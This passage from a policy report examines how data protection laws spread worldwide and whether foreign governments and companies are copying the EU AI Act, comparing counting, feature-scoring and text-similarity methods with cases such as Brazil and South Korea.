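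DellaVigna and Kim found that the spread of policies between American states has become more political than geographical. In the last two decades, states have been more likely to adopt a policy when the party that controls them also controls the states that already have it, even after allowing for voters' preferences. A model of state AI laws that gives weight only to geographical neighbours could miss this channel. But shared party control can also be a common exposure, because national party groups may send the same proposal to several states at once.

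Models of how policies spread among US states cannot directly test a Brussels effect, although they could test whether states with many technology exporters adopt EU-like provisions sooner. States also face common shocks of their own, such as the federal executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws, which reached all of them at once but was probably more welcome in some than in others.

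### The data an AI study would need

An international study of AI rules comparable to the environmental studies would need a fixed set of countries and a fixed list of provisions drawn from several legal systems. Each provision would need a code for every country and year, including those where it was absent. Coders would have to record when each provision became law, when a government weakened or repealed it, and whether it was binding. Covering 60 countries and 30 provisions from 2016 to 2026 would require 19,800 codes, although coders would need to read new material only when a law changed.

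Counting each coded provision as a separate observation would overstate the evidence, because a parliament may adopt fifteen provisions of a general AI statute in a single vote. Treating them as fifteen independent decisions would repeat the mistake of treating Hungary's 23 pairs as 23 decisions. The uncertainty has to reflect the number of governments and separate laws, however many provisions each law contains.

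Exposure to the EU market would be harder to measure for AI than for cars. Perkins and Neumayer could use the customs category for vehicles and parts, which records the value of each country's sales to every other country. AI has no such category, because trade statistics usually group AI services with other computer services. A company that sells access to a model through an American cloud provider may not even appear as an exporter from its own country. Researchers could survey companies about their EU customers or use total exports of computer services, but either would measure exposure less precisely than the car data did. Random measurement errors usually bias an estimated effect towards zero, so a weak result could mean either that the Brussels effect is small or that the measure is poor.

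## What the spread of data protection laws shows

Far more countries have data protection laws, which govern how companies and governments handle information about people, than have AI statutes. These laws are also the usual precedent cited for an AI Brussels effect. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called in 2019 for an AI version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

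### A count of 172 countries

The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf has published running tables of data protection laws since 2011. *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* lists every country that had one by 15 March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973. An average of 3.3 countries a year passed their first law over the whole period, and 5.4 a year have done so since 2020.

The tables have a stricter test for inclusion than a keyword search. Greenleaf (2018), in *Convention 108 and Convention 108+*, defines a data privacy law by nine elements common to two agreements of the early 1980s: the OECD's non-binding privacy guidelines and Convention 108, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A budget act that mentions personal data would fail this test. Laws can pass even if they cover only government agencies or only companies. The 128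 "countries" in the 2018 tables include 18 that were not sovereign states.

*Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's count for the IAPP (the privacy professionals' association), includes only comprehensive laws already in effect. Greenleaf's tables also include partial laws and laws enacted but not yet in force, which could explain most of the difference between the two totals.

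Each country enters Greenleaf's total once, when it passes its first data protection law. Albania passed its first in March 2008 and replaced it in December 2024 with one that, according to CEPA's map of the GDPR's spread, states its alignment with the GDPR. The new law brought Albania closer to the EU but did not change the total. In 2019 and 2020, thirteen countries passed first laws and thirteen others updated existing ones, so a count of new adopters would have missed half of the countries that acted. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions now matter more than new laws.

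### Ten features of EU law

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018, contained ten principles that neither of the earlier agreements had, including limits on exporting personal data to countries with weaker protection and extra safeguards for sensitive data. In a 2012 article, *The Influence of European Data Privacy Standards Outside Europe*, Greenleaf examined 33 of the 39 national laws then in force outside Europe, using the ten principles as markers of European influence.

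Siegmann and Anderljung report that 19 of the 33 laws had at least seven of the ten features, including 13 with nine or ten, and that the other 14 had six or fewer. The average could therefore be anywhere between 4.8 and 7.9, which is consistent with the often-quoted average of about seven but does not establish it. In 2018 Greenleaf gave an average of at least seven for the 75 laws then in force outside Europe, and six for those of the largest economies. Siegmann and Anderljung treated this average as a minimum when they wrote that all 75 laws had at least seven features. That is very unlikely, since 14 of the 33 laws had fewer than seven a few years earlier.

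A feature score is better evidence of EU influence than a count because it excludes elements a country could have taken from elsewhere. The count treats a law with only the nine basic elements the same as one that also has nine of the ten EU features. But a drafter could have written the first law using only the OECD guidelines, while the drafter of the second had probably read the Directive or a law modelled on it.

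The score gives an export limit the same weight as an opt-out from direct marketing, and it doesn't account for how strict each rule is. Limits on exporting data appeared in 28 of the 33 laws, but Greenleaf found that their strength varied widely. The score also counts only European features, so it has the same bias as a codebook drawn from the EU AI Act.

### Scoring Brazil's law

Brazil passed its general data protection law in August 2018, less than three months after the GDPR began to apply. The ten older features cannot show whether the GDPR itself influenced Brazil's law, because they had been available since 1995. In November 2018 Greenleaf surveyed ten newer standards, most of which appear in both the GDPR and Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised treaty. The table compares his entries for Brazil with the text of the law.

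| Standard | Greenleaf's survey | Text of the Brazilian law |
|---|---|---|
| Authority can make binding decisions and impose fines | Yes | Yes |
| Right to object to processing | Yes | Only where the processing breaks the law |
| Duty to report serious breaches to the authority | Not listed | Yes |
| Stronger consent | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric or genetic data count as sensitive | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory data protection officers | Yes | Yes |
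| Direct liability for firms that process data for others | Yes | Yes |
| Authorities must cooperate on international complaints | Not listed | No duty specific to complaints |
| Companies must be able to demonstrate compliance | Not listed | Yes |
| Impact assessments for high-risk processing | Yes | When the authority asks for one |

Greenleaf's survey gives Brazil seven out of ten. A generous reading of the text gives nine, because it adds the duties to report breaches and to demonstrate compliance. A strict reader would remove the right to object and the impact assessments from those nine, leaving a different set of seven from Greenleaf's. Greenleaf had assessed 30 of 69 laws and labelled the survey a minimum, so the missing entries may only mean that it was incomplete.

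Even an incomplete survey is more informative than a count of countries with a law. Benin and Mauritius appear under eight of the ten standards, Japan under two and India under one, but each country adds one to the count.

Brazil's score still does not show whether the drafters followed the EU or the Council of Europe. Greenleaf lists nine innovations in the GDPR that Convention 108+ does not explicitly include, and these are better markers of EU influence. Brazil's law has several of them. It requires data protection officers, lets people move their data to another provider, and applies to foreign companies that serve people in Brazil. However, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, while Brazil's limit is 2 per cent of revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. Both laws would be coded yes for "fines linked to revenue" despite this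 difference.

### Adequacy, treaties and trade

*From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023), a study of China, lists five explanations that the political scientist Colin Bennett proposed in 1992 for the growing similarity of privacy laws. Countries may face the same technology, copy one another, share a network of experts, follow an international organisation, or yield to pressure from a stronger state. Greenleaf's total includes laws adopted for each of these reasons.

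The EU's *adequacy* procedure is the clearest form of pressure. Companies can send personal data from the EU to another country without extra safeguards, such as special contracts, only if the European Commission decides that the country's protection is adequate. This gives governments a commercial reason to pass a law like the EU's, and Japan received a favourable decision after strengthening its rules. But by 2022 the Commission had approved only 14 jurisdictions, far fewer than had data protection laws. Others may have passed laws in the hope of approval, though the number of approvals doesn't measure this.

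Ferracane et al. (2023) estimated the value of EU approval using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as their size and the distance between them. They controlled for trade agreements and other arrangements on data flows. Countries with an adequacy decision had 6 to 14 per cent more digital trade. Most of the effect came from the EU's arrangements with the United States, which had not copied the EU's law and has no general federal privacy law. The study measures the size of the incentive, but not how many governments responded to it.

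The Commission has applied the adequacy test flexibly. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, found that the EU negotiated with Japan and the United States and accepted different routes to adequacy. Greenleaf notes that a country can pass the test with rules that protect only data arriving from the EU, as in the draft decision on Japan. An analyst who measured convergence by adequacy would therefore score Japan as equivalent to the EU, even though Japan appears under only two of Greenleaf's ten newer standards.

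Convention 108 creates a legal obligation instead of a commercial incentive. By November 2018 it had 53 parties: all 47 members of the Council of Europe at the time, plus Cape Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay. *The ‘Strasbourg Effect’ on data protection in light of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (Bygrave, 2021) treats the treaty's influence as a separate effect, named after the Council's home city. The two effects are hard to separate because the treaty and EU law influenced each other. The treaty inspired the Directive, and *The European model*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes how the Council of Europe later amended the treaty to follow EU law.

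The GDPR tells the European Commission to consider membership of Convention 108 when it assesses whether a country's data protection is adequate. Greenleaf (2018), in *‘Modernised’ Data Protection Convention 108 and the GDPR*, expected membership to help a country's application but was unsure that it would be enough. A government may therefore join the treaty to adopt a common standard, to gain easier access to European data, or both, and a database would record the same event in each case.

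Trade agreements can spread data protection laws but also weaken some of their protections. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that came into force in December 2018, requires members to have a legal framework for protecting personal information, which should raise the number of countries with laws. It also requires them to let businesses send data abroad unless a restriction passes a four-part test. Greenleaf asked whether Mexico could comply with both this rule and Convention 108, which allows transfers to non-members only if protection there is adequate. If Mexico loosened its export limits to satisfy the pact, its feature score would fall, but the number of countries with laws would stay the same.

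### Did companies carry the GDPR abroad?

As with car emission standards, companies that already comply with EU rules may lobby for the same rules at home. Siegmann and Anderljung found little reported evidence of this. Senior executives of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft had called for a law like the GDPR in the United States, but it is hard to tell whether their companies lobbied for one. The only clear case they found of EU rules spreading this way was in environmental auditing.

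The argument also depends on companies applying EU rules outside the EU. In *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law*, Frankenreiter tested this with the privacy policies of 696 websites, recorded every week from November 2017 to October 2019. The GDPR took effect during this period, in May 2018. Many American services changed their policies, but only a small minority gave American users the GDPR's protections. Most gave Europeans stronger protection than Americans.

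Frankenreiter's result counts against the view that separate treatment is too expensive for online services, although a policy is only a public promise, and a company could promise Europeans more while handling everyone's data in the same way. The result also shows why the best-known examples are misleading. Google and Facebook announced new policies for users everywhere, and they received far more attention than the hundreds of services that did not. Even Facebook later made an exception when its messaging service WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021, as some of the most criticised parts applied only outside Europe.

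### How much of the text is copied

McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the wording of the laws themselves. One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, breaks each text into short sequences and calculates how few of them two texts share:

distance = 1 − (sequences in both texts / sequences in either text)

If two laws each contain 1,000 distinct sequences and share 400 of them, the distance is 1 − 400 / 1,600 = 0.75. Identical texts have a distance of 0. A second measure, the cosine distance, also accounts for how often each sequence appears.

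To interpret the results, McNicholas and Crum applied both measures to pairs of laws with a known relationship.

| Pair | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act 1956 and Britain's of 1948 (known copying) | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| US Copyright Act 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne 1710 (known influence) | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| Italian and US rules of evidence (known influence) | 0.921 | 0.710 |
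| US and German tax provisions (unrelated) | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | 0.752 | 0.386 |

The average pair of data protection laws is about as close as the first American copyright act was to its British model. But American law influenced the Italian rules, and they still score almost the same as the unrelated tax provisions on the Jaccard measure. A large distance is therefore weak evidence that one country ignored another's law, particularly when the laws are in different languages.

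The share of pairs that count as similar also depends on the measure. It is 14.06 per cent with the Jaccard threshold and 1.39 per cent with the cosine threshold. For 148 laws, that would be roughly 1,530 and 150 pairs, respectively.

McNicholas and Crum found more direct copies than at any earlier time, but regional groups of similar laws were more common than copies of the EU's own text. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda both allow companies to process data "to administer justice" or to exercise a function conferred by law. Zambia and Zimbabwe instead refer to the public interest, as the GDPR does. The Caribbean wording closely follows Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, so the two countries may have shared a British source instead of copying each other. Zimbabwe also accepts implied consent, which the GDPR does not, and a yes/no code for "consent required" would hide that difference.

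McNicholas and Crum also tried to separate imitation from learning, which should take longer because a legislature has to wait for another law's results. They compared data protection laws with other laws that had spread between governments, including gaming compacts, which are gambling agreements between American states and Native American tribes. In the four most similar pairs of data protection laws, the two laws were an average of 3.5 years apart, compared with more than eight years for gaming compacts. Adoption of data protection laws paused for 13.5 per cent of the period studied, compared with 75.7 per cent for the compacts. They concluded that imitation drove many of the new laws.

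The evidence for imitation is suggestive, but four pairs is a very small sample. Even when two neighbours passed laws close together, the second government may have studied the issue first, because both could have spent years observing the EU's Directive. Pauses are also likely to be rare when well over a hundred governments can act, since one of them will usually be passing a law for its own reasons. The study's evidence of similar wording is more convincing than its evidence of motive, and the study does not estimate how many laws came from imitation, adequacy or treaty obligations.

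### Laws without a regulator

A country can copy the EU's rules into its own law long before it can enforce them. In November 2018 Greenleaf listed nine countries whose laws provided for a data protection authority but which had not yet appointed one. Angola was among them, seven years after passing its law. So was Brazil, despite scoring seven out of ten, and it postponed penalties until August 2021. Eight other countries' laws did not provide for an authority.

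Some of these gaps have closed slowly. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports new agencies in Ecuador and Indonesia, and rules to bring India's 2023 data protection act into force. In an adoption-timing model, each country would count as an adopter from the year it passed its law, when companies there still had little reason to comply.

Even an active regulator may apply copied words differently. *Same text, different meaning* (2025) compares the GDPR with China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The two laws are worded similarly, but the article argues that the Chinese law has a different meaning because earlier legislation and court practice shaped Chinese ideas of "risk". In *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*, Boshe and Goberna Caride (2024) report that some scholars doubt whether a uniform copy of the EU framework suits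 countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. A text similarity score would be high in all these cases.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

Data protection law and AI rules apply to the same large companies, and data protection law already governs some AI. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the 1995 Data Protection Directive also limited such decisions. A tracker that includes only laws about AI leaves these rules out, so it can date a country's first controls on automated decisions decades too late.

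Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that features specific to data protection caused a substantial part of the GDPR's *de facto* effect. Data rules apply at the start of a product's development, so a company that wants separate versions has to divide its systems early. The GDPR also protects anyone physically in the EU, wherever the company is based, and its adequacy procedure rewards countries with similar laws. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the proposed AI Act to reach less far abroad. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that the final Act covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, so the difference in legal reach is smaller than they expected.

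Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no adequacy procedure, so a government that copies it does not gain easier access to the EU for its companies. The nearest equivalent lets the EU accept testing bodies from countries with which it has an agreement, but it does not recognise those countries' AI laws. Almada expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR for other reasons too: governments have more rival regulatory models to choose from, some lack the expertise to run the EU's system, and companies may lobby against rules they find burdensome. Almada notes that testing these predictions will take time.

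Siegmann and Anderljung treated the GDPR as a case of strong *de facto* influence and asked whether AI rules would match it. If most American websites kept separate terms for Europeans, as Frankenreiter's results suggest, that influence was weaker than they assumed.

Early comparisons between the spread of the AI Act and that of the Data Protection Directive are unreliable. By December 2026, thirty months had passed since the EU signed the AI Act. In April 1998, thirty months after the EU adopted the Directive, member states still had six months to put it into national law. Greenleaf's 2012 study came almost seventeen years after the Directive. A handful of foreign AI statutes in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the Act has failed to spread, and it gives no reason to expect 172 of them.

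### Methods that carry over

Greenleaf's way of choosing features would also work for AI laws. The OECD's AI Principles of 2019 and the Council of Europe's AI treaty could serve as the baseline, as the agreements of the early 1980s did for privacy. Transparency and accountability are already in that baseline, so their presence in a new law would be weak evidence of EU influence. A conformity assessment before sale or a threshold of 10^25 training calculations would be stronger evidence. The main weakness of Greenleaf's list is that a law cannot score high on another model, and adding features from Chinese, Korean or American rules would correct this.

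Each coded feature needs a date because both the GDPR and the laws modeled on it change. Albania's score, for example, should rise in 2024, sixteen years after its first law. The European Commission has also proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, so a foreign law drafted to match the 2018 text could become less similar to EU law without being amended. An AI tracker would have the same problem with the postponed high-risk rules, and would need to store each version of the EU AI Act alongside each version of the foreign law.

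To measure enforcement, a tracker could record when a duty takes effect, when the government appoints a regulator and when that regulator first imposes a penalty. The gap between the first and last dates would distinguish a working law from one like Angola's in 2018. Some countries would have no penalties because companies complied, so where that field is empty, the tracker would need to note whether the regulator had investigated anyone.

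A database could record evidence of influence in its own field, with the quotation or document that supports it. Albania's law names the GDPR as its standard, which is strong evidence. Ma Xiuhong, a former Chinese vice minister of commerce, said that China had borrowed from European competition law when it wrote its own. The European Commission funded part of China's policy work on data protection, which establishes contact but not that the drafters accepted the advice. If the only evidence is that a foreign law came later and uses similar words, the field should record that too, because the law in Antigua and Barbados would fit that description even if the similarity came from a shared British source.

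## Is the EU AI Act being followed abroad?

In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that parts of it would probably spread abroad through both foreign laws and companies. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the same year, was more sceptical, predicting that the Act would inspire some foreign laws but not set a worldwide standard.

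### A forecast to look back on

The table compares Siegmann and Anderljung's main expectations with the position in December 2026.

| Expectation in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Foreign governments will adopt some EU-inspired AI rules | Vietnam has, and South Korea has probably borrowed parts |
| Countries that trade heavily with the EU are the most likely to do so | The UK and Switzerland trade heavily with the EU and have no general AI statute |
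| China is more likely than the United States to follow the EU | China has no general AI statute, and Colorado has passed one that US lawyers describe as EU-influenced |
| Companies will sell some EU-compliant high-risk products elsewhere | The high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027 |
| Developers of foundation models may apply EU requirements worldwide | Several have signed an EU code, but its effect outside Europe is disputed |

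Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast is hard to score because it has no dates or probabilities and covers only "parts" of the EU's rules, so one borrowed clause in one country would arguably fulfil it. Its predictions about specific products are easier to test. The pair expected companies to apply EU rules abroad for medical devices, some worker management systems and certain legal software, but not for credit scoring, whose markets are more regional. If companies eventually treat medical devices and credit scoring alike, something other than market structure must explain it. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5–15 per cent of the EU's AI market, so most AI products would be unaffected even if this part of the forecast came true.

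The four forms of the Brussels effect that Greenleaf distinguishes each need their own evidence.

| Effect | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| EU law binds a foreign company directly | The Act's rules on scope and the company's business in the EU |
| A foreign legislature emulates the Act | The text of the foreign law and the record of its drafting |
| A company chooses to apply EU rules outside the EU | Its products and practices in other markets |
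| EU policies enter international agreements or technical standards | The negotiating record and the national laws that follow |

### Few foreign copies

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) looked for foreign laws modelled on the AI Act and found few. Peru stood out, with two AI laws that resembled the EU's and seventeen bills, although analysts doubted it had the means to enforce them. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches.

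Several of these cases need updating or correcting:

- *Canada.* Bologa describes the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as still under debate. It had already lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills.
- *Brazil.* The Senate approved its AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk rules. It was still a bill on 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset.
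- *Peru.* The main AI law predates the EU's, so any borrowing must have come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal or later drafts. A decree of September 2025 added detailed rules, including a list of high-risk uses.
- *South Korea.* The AI Basic Act uses the language of risk and transparency but does not require outside checks before launch. Its fines stop at 30 million won, about €21,000, whereas the EU's can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.
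- *Norway.* Bologa reports that Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take over most EU single-market law, so this is closer to Malta's position than to a free choice.
- *South Africa.* With the draft national AI policy withdrawn, there is no current text to compare with the EU's.

Bologa's account also predates the statutes of Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Kazakhstan's law bans some practices that the EU bans, including forms of social scoring, and Vietnam's is the foreign law most similar to the EU Act so far. A count of copies can therefore go out of date quickly, though these two cases do not make copying widespread.

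The choice of countries also matters. Most of those that Bologa discusses are rich, and some have strong technology industries of their own. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) describes the Act as a growing global reference point and warns poorer countries that copying it would raise costs and slow the adoption of AI. ITIF opposes that kind of regulation, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but some evidence is consistent with its account of the Act's influence. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Greenleaf cites a Chilean bill as an example of emulation. Rich countries may be declining the EU's model while some others consider it. Most of the evidence from the second group consists of drafts, which may never become law, as happened with Canada's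 bill.

Bologa collects several explanations for why few laws copy the Act. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo argues that the Act's combination of product audits, tests for effects on fundamental rights and voluntary codes is hard for even EU lawyers to follow. Companies must also pay for assessments and documentation before they sell a product, while Britain and Japan let them release it and monitor it afterwards. Governments that agreed with the EU about privacy may expect more benefit than harm from AI.

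### What a copy would carry

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expected the Act to have a Brussels effect but doubted that it would be a good thing. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law, which defines risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That definition suits a machine that might injure its operator better than it suits harms to rights that are hard to measure, or practices that do little damage each time but a great deal in total. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so companies and private standards bodies decide much of what they mean.

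A foreign legislature that copied the Act would therefore copy these weaknesses too, without the other EU laws that partly make up for them. In a text comparison, its law would count as a successful export of European rules even if it protected people poorly. A country that wrote its own strong law on rights would score as distant from the EU, although it shared the EU's stated aims.

Almada and Radu were also concerned about the Council of Europe's AI treaty, arguing that the EU was using the negotiations to shape it along the lines of the Act. Switzerland plans to implement the treaty by changing existing laws, so EU ideas could enter Swiss law through the treaty while a database recorded only the treaty itself.

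Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions whether AI rules spread by one-way export from the EU. Under *experimentalist governance*, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, governments that face the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. Crum argues that AI fits this theory better than data protection did because its risks are less well understood, companies may want regulation to build customers' trust in their products, and a few large firms may not dominate the market as they do online. Crum also finds the Act procedural and open-ended, which makes it a poor template for other countries.

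Crum made this assessment in advance because it was too early for an empirical test. Testing it will be difficult even later, because the theory allows policies to converge when governments learn the same lessons and to remain distinct when their circumstances differ. The direction of borrowing offers a better test. If the EU sets the standard, other countries should borrow features from EU law. Under experimentalism, the EU should also borrow features from others, and a single foreign law should mix features from several places.

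### How software detects borrowed text

To find where a clause came from, researchers can compare it with earlier laws by computer. The simplest method is to search for shared word sequences, as McNicholas and Crum did with data protection laws. Long matches are the strongest evidence of copying, because two drafters rarely write the same twenty words by chance. But one changed word breaks a sequence, so the method misses lightly edited text.

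*Alignment* can detect similar passages even when the wording has been edited. The software lines up two passages, adds points for matching words, subtracts points for substitutions and gaps, and finds the stretch with the highest score. Take two invented clauses, "providers shall keep records for ten years" and "providers must keep the records for five years". If each match adds 2 points and each substitution or gap subtracts 1, the five matches add 10 points and the three differences subtract 3, for a score of 7. Two identical seven-word clauses would score 14. The longest sequence the two clauses share is only two words, "records for", so alignment catches a resemblance that sequence matching would miss. However, the change from ten years to five, the only difference a company would care about, lowers the score no more than the change from "shall" to "must".

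Both methods tend to match standard legal wording, since almost every statute sets the date it enters into force and gives a minister power to make further rules. One remedy is to weight each term by its rarity, using log(N / n), where N is the number of laws in the collection and n is the number that contain the term. If 90 of 100 laws contain "risk" and 5 contain "conformity assessment", the weights are about 0.11 and 3.0, so a shared use of the rarer term counts about 28 times as much.

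Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, applied a related weighting method, among others, to the EU Act and four executive orders that President Trump issued in 2025, one of them on permits for data centres. The Act made heavy use of words such as "high-risk", "provider" and "conformity", while the orders favoured "policy", "national" and "leadership". Both used terms such as "safety" and "accountability" but built different systems around them. Part of the contrast probably comes from the type of document, since a statute sets rules for companies while an executive order directs government agencies.

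*Embeddings* rely less on exact wording. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. This helps with translated laws, but it also makes any two clauses on the same subject look alike, whatever their origin. The lists for "companies must obtain certification" and "companies may obtain certification" may differ very little, yet readers of the Korean act disagree about whether certification is mandatory.

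None of the methods identifies whether two similar laws drew on a common source. The EU Act defines an AI system in 51 words, and the last 30 match the OECD's November 2023 definition word for word. Almada notes that the Act includes the OECD's wording. A country that copied the OECD without looking at EU law would therefore still match the EU closely, and software that compared its law only with the EU's would report a Brussels effect.

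### Tracing three parts of the Korean act

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines an AI system in terms that, at first sight, resemble the EU's. Both definitions mention levels of autonomy and systems that infer their outputs. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* (Musthafa and Arundhati, 2025) reproduces the EU definition in full. The table breaks the definition into parts and adds the two OECD versions.

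| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU Act, 2024 | Korean act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying levels of autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system "infers" outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objectives | Given by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Given |
| Listed outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
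| Environments affected | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual | Real and virtual |

The Korean definition matches the 2019 OECD text in three places where the EU's differs from it. In the two places where the Korean definition departs from the 2019 text, it matches both the OECD's revision and the EU Act. Every part could therefore have come from the OECD's two versions, and South Korea has been an OECD member since 1996. The drafters most likely started from the 2019 wording and later added ideas from the revision, though they could have taken the additions from the EU's text. The definition therefore provides almost no evidence of EU influence.

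Translation could hide one of the three clues to the Korean law's origin. The Korean word for the first kind of environment means "real" or "actual", but a translator who knew the EU Act might well write "physical", which would make the English text match the EU's. Comparing the Korean law with a Korean version of the OECD text would avoid the problem.

The act's list of high-impact uses gives more reason to suspect European influence. Like the EU Act, the act names areas in the statute, lets the government add to them, and places duties on the companies involved. Drinking water and student assessment have close equivalents on the EU's list. Each government could have decided independently that water supply is important, but a closed list of sensitive uses with its own duties is a specific design, and the Commission had published one in April 2021.

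The EU, South Korea and the United States have all regulated AI models by computing power, but South Korea's threshold suggests American rather than EU influence. It is 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's. The same figure appears in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it for a reporting duty, and in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Schwab and colleagues discuss.

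One law thus has a definition that probably comes from the OECD, a list of uses that may come from the EU and a threshold that probably comes from the United States. Crum's theory predicts this mixture. Under a codebook derived from EU law, "AI system defined", "high-risk list" and "computing threshold" would count as three matches with the EU.

Brazil's bill shows why drafts matter as well as final texts. The 2023 version defined an AI system by its use of machine learning or of logic and knowledge representation. The EU Council's 2022 drafts had such a phrase, but the final EU definition does not. Software that compared Brazil's bill only with the final Act would miss what looks like a direct borrowing. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 dropped the phrase and moved close to the OECD's 2023 wording. This made the bill's definition more like the final EU one, even though its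 apparent source had changed from the EU to the OECD.

### Evidence from the drafters

Drafting records, citations and interviews, which trackers rarely include, can settle questions that a law's final text leaves open. A ministry's explanatory report may name the foreign laws it considered, including those it rejected. Successive drafts show when a phrase first appeared and whose comments came before it. Interviews can reveal whether officials chose a rule because they admired it, because exporters asked for it or because a trade partner insisted on it.

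Some governments name the sources of their AI policies. According to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), Nigeria's national AI strategy of September 2025 explicitly drew on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that 193 countries have endorsed. The foundation reports the same of strategies or plans from Kenya, Mauritius and Ghana. UNESCO is a partner in the foundation's project, so the foundation has some interest in showing UNESCO's influence, but anyone can check the citations. Without these citations, a researcher who found terms such as "human oversight" in all four documents might have credited the EU.

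Musthafa and Arundhati compared legal texts and concluded that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had taken elements of the EU Act into its policy documents. ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance sorts uses by the probability and severity of harm, but this similarity may not come from the EU Act. The guide closely follows Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, and Singapore published that method before the Commission proposed the Act.

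The weight a finding deserves depends on how often it would appear without EU influence. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a foreign law borrowed from the EU. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Finding | Chance if the law borrowed from the EU | Chance if it did not | Researcher's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD-style definition of an AI system | 90% | 80% | 53% |
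| Compulsory conformity assessment before sale | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Drafting report names the EU Act as a model | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Drafting report does not name the EU Act | 70% | 99% | 41% |

The definition barely changes the estimate of EU influence, because most laws would include it anyway. A drafting report that doesn't mention the EU lowers the estimate only slightly, because many governments borrow without saying so. Drafters may also have reasons to understate or overstate EU influence. Almada expects some legislators to deliberately avoid following the EU in the name of digital sovereignty, and officials in those countries would be unlikely to disclose what they borrowed. Elsewhere, drafters may cite EU law to make a domestic decision look respectable.

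### Companies that cite the Act

Many companies sell AI in countries whose governments have shown no interest in EU law, so the Act could spread without foreign statutes. In *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), the Center for AI Policy expected large American firms to stay in the EU market and generally comply with the Act even in their US operations.

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published what it called evidence that the EU AI Act influences companies abroad, based on public disclosures and survey answers from 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 13 per cent of these companies had a formal AI governance framework, 53 per cent of those with a framework cited the Act, and 47 per cent of those citing it had headquarters outside the EU.

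Thirteen per cent of the 2,973 companies is about 386. About 205 of these cited the Act, and nearly half of those, about 96 companies, were from outside the EU. Most of the 96 were large. About 34 of them (35 per cent) were American, and about 18 of the American companies were in information technology.

The earlier edition, *Responsible AI in Practice*, describes how the foundation chose its sample. Staff gave each industry a share of the sample based on the risks AI posed to its workers and to human rights. Within each industry they picked the largest companies by market value and number of employees, then adjusted the list to about 60 per cent from developed markets and 40 per cent from emerging ones. Investors could nominate companies, which replaced lower-ranked ones. Staff dropped companies that had published too little to code. The sample suits investors, but it over-represents large,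 international companies that publish a lot, which are the ones most likely to do business in Europe and mention its laws.

The 47 per cent also depends on how many non-EU companies are in the sample. The earlier edition, with one company fewer, had 676 companies from Europe outside the UK, some of them Swiss or Norwegian, so at least 2,296 were from outside the EU. If the later sample had the same make-up, at most about 4 per cent of non-EU companies cited the Act, compared with at least 16 per cent of EU companies. If the foundation had sampled equal numbers of EU and non-EU companies, and these citation rates had held, only about a fifth of the citing companies would have been from outside the EU.

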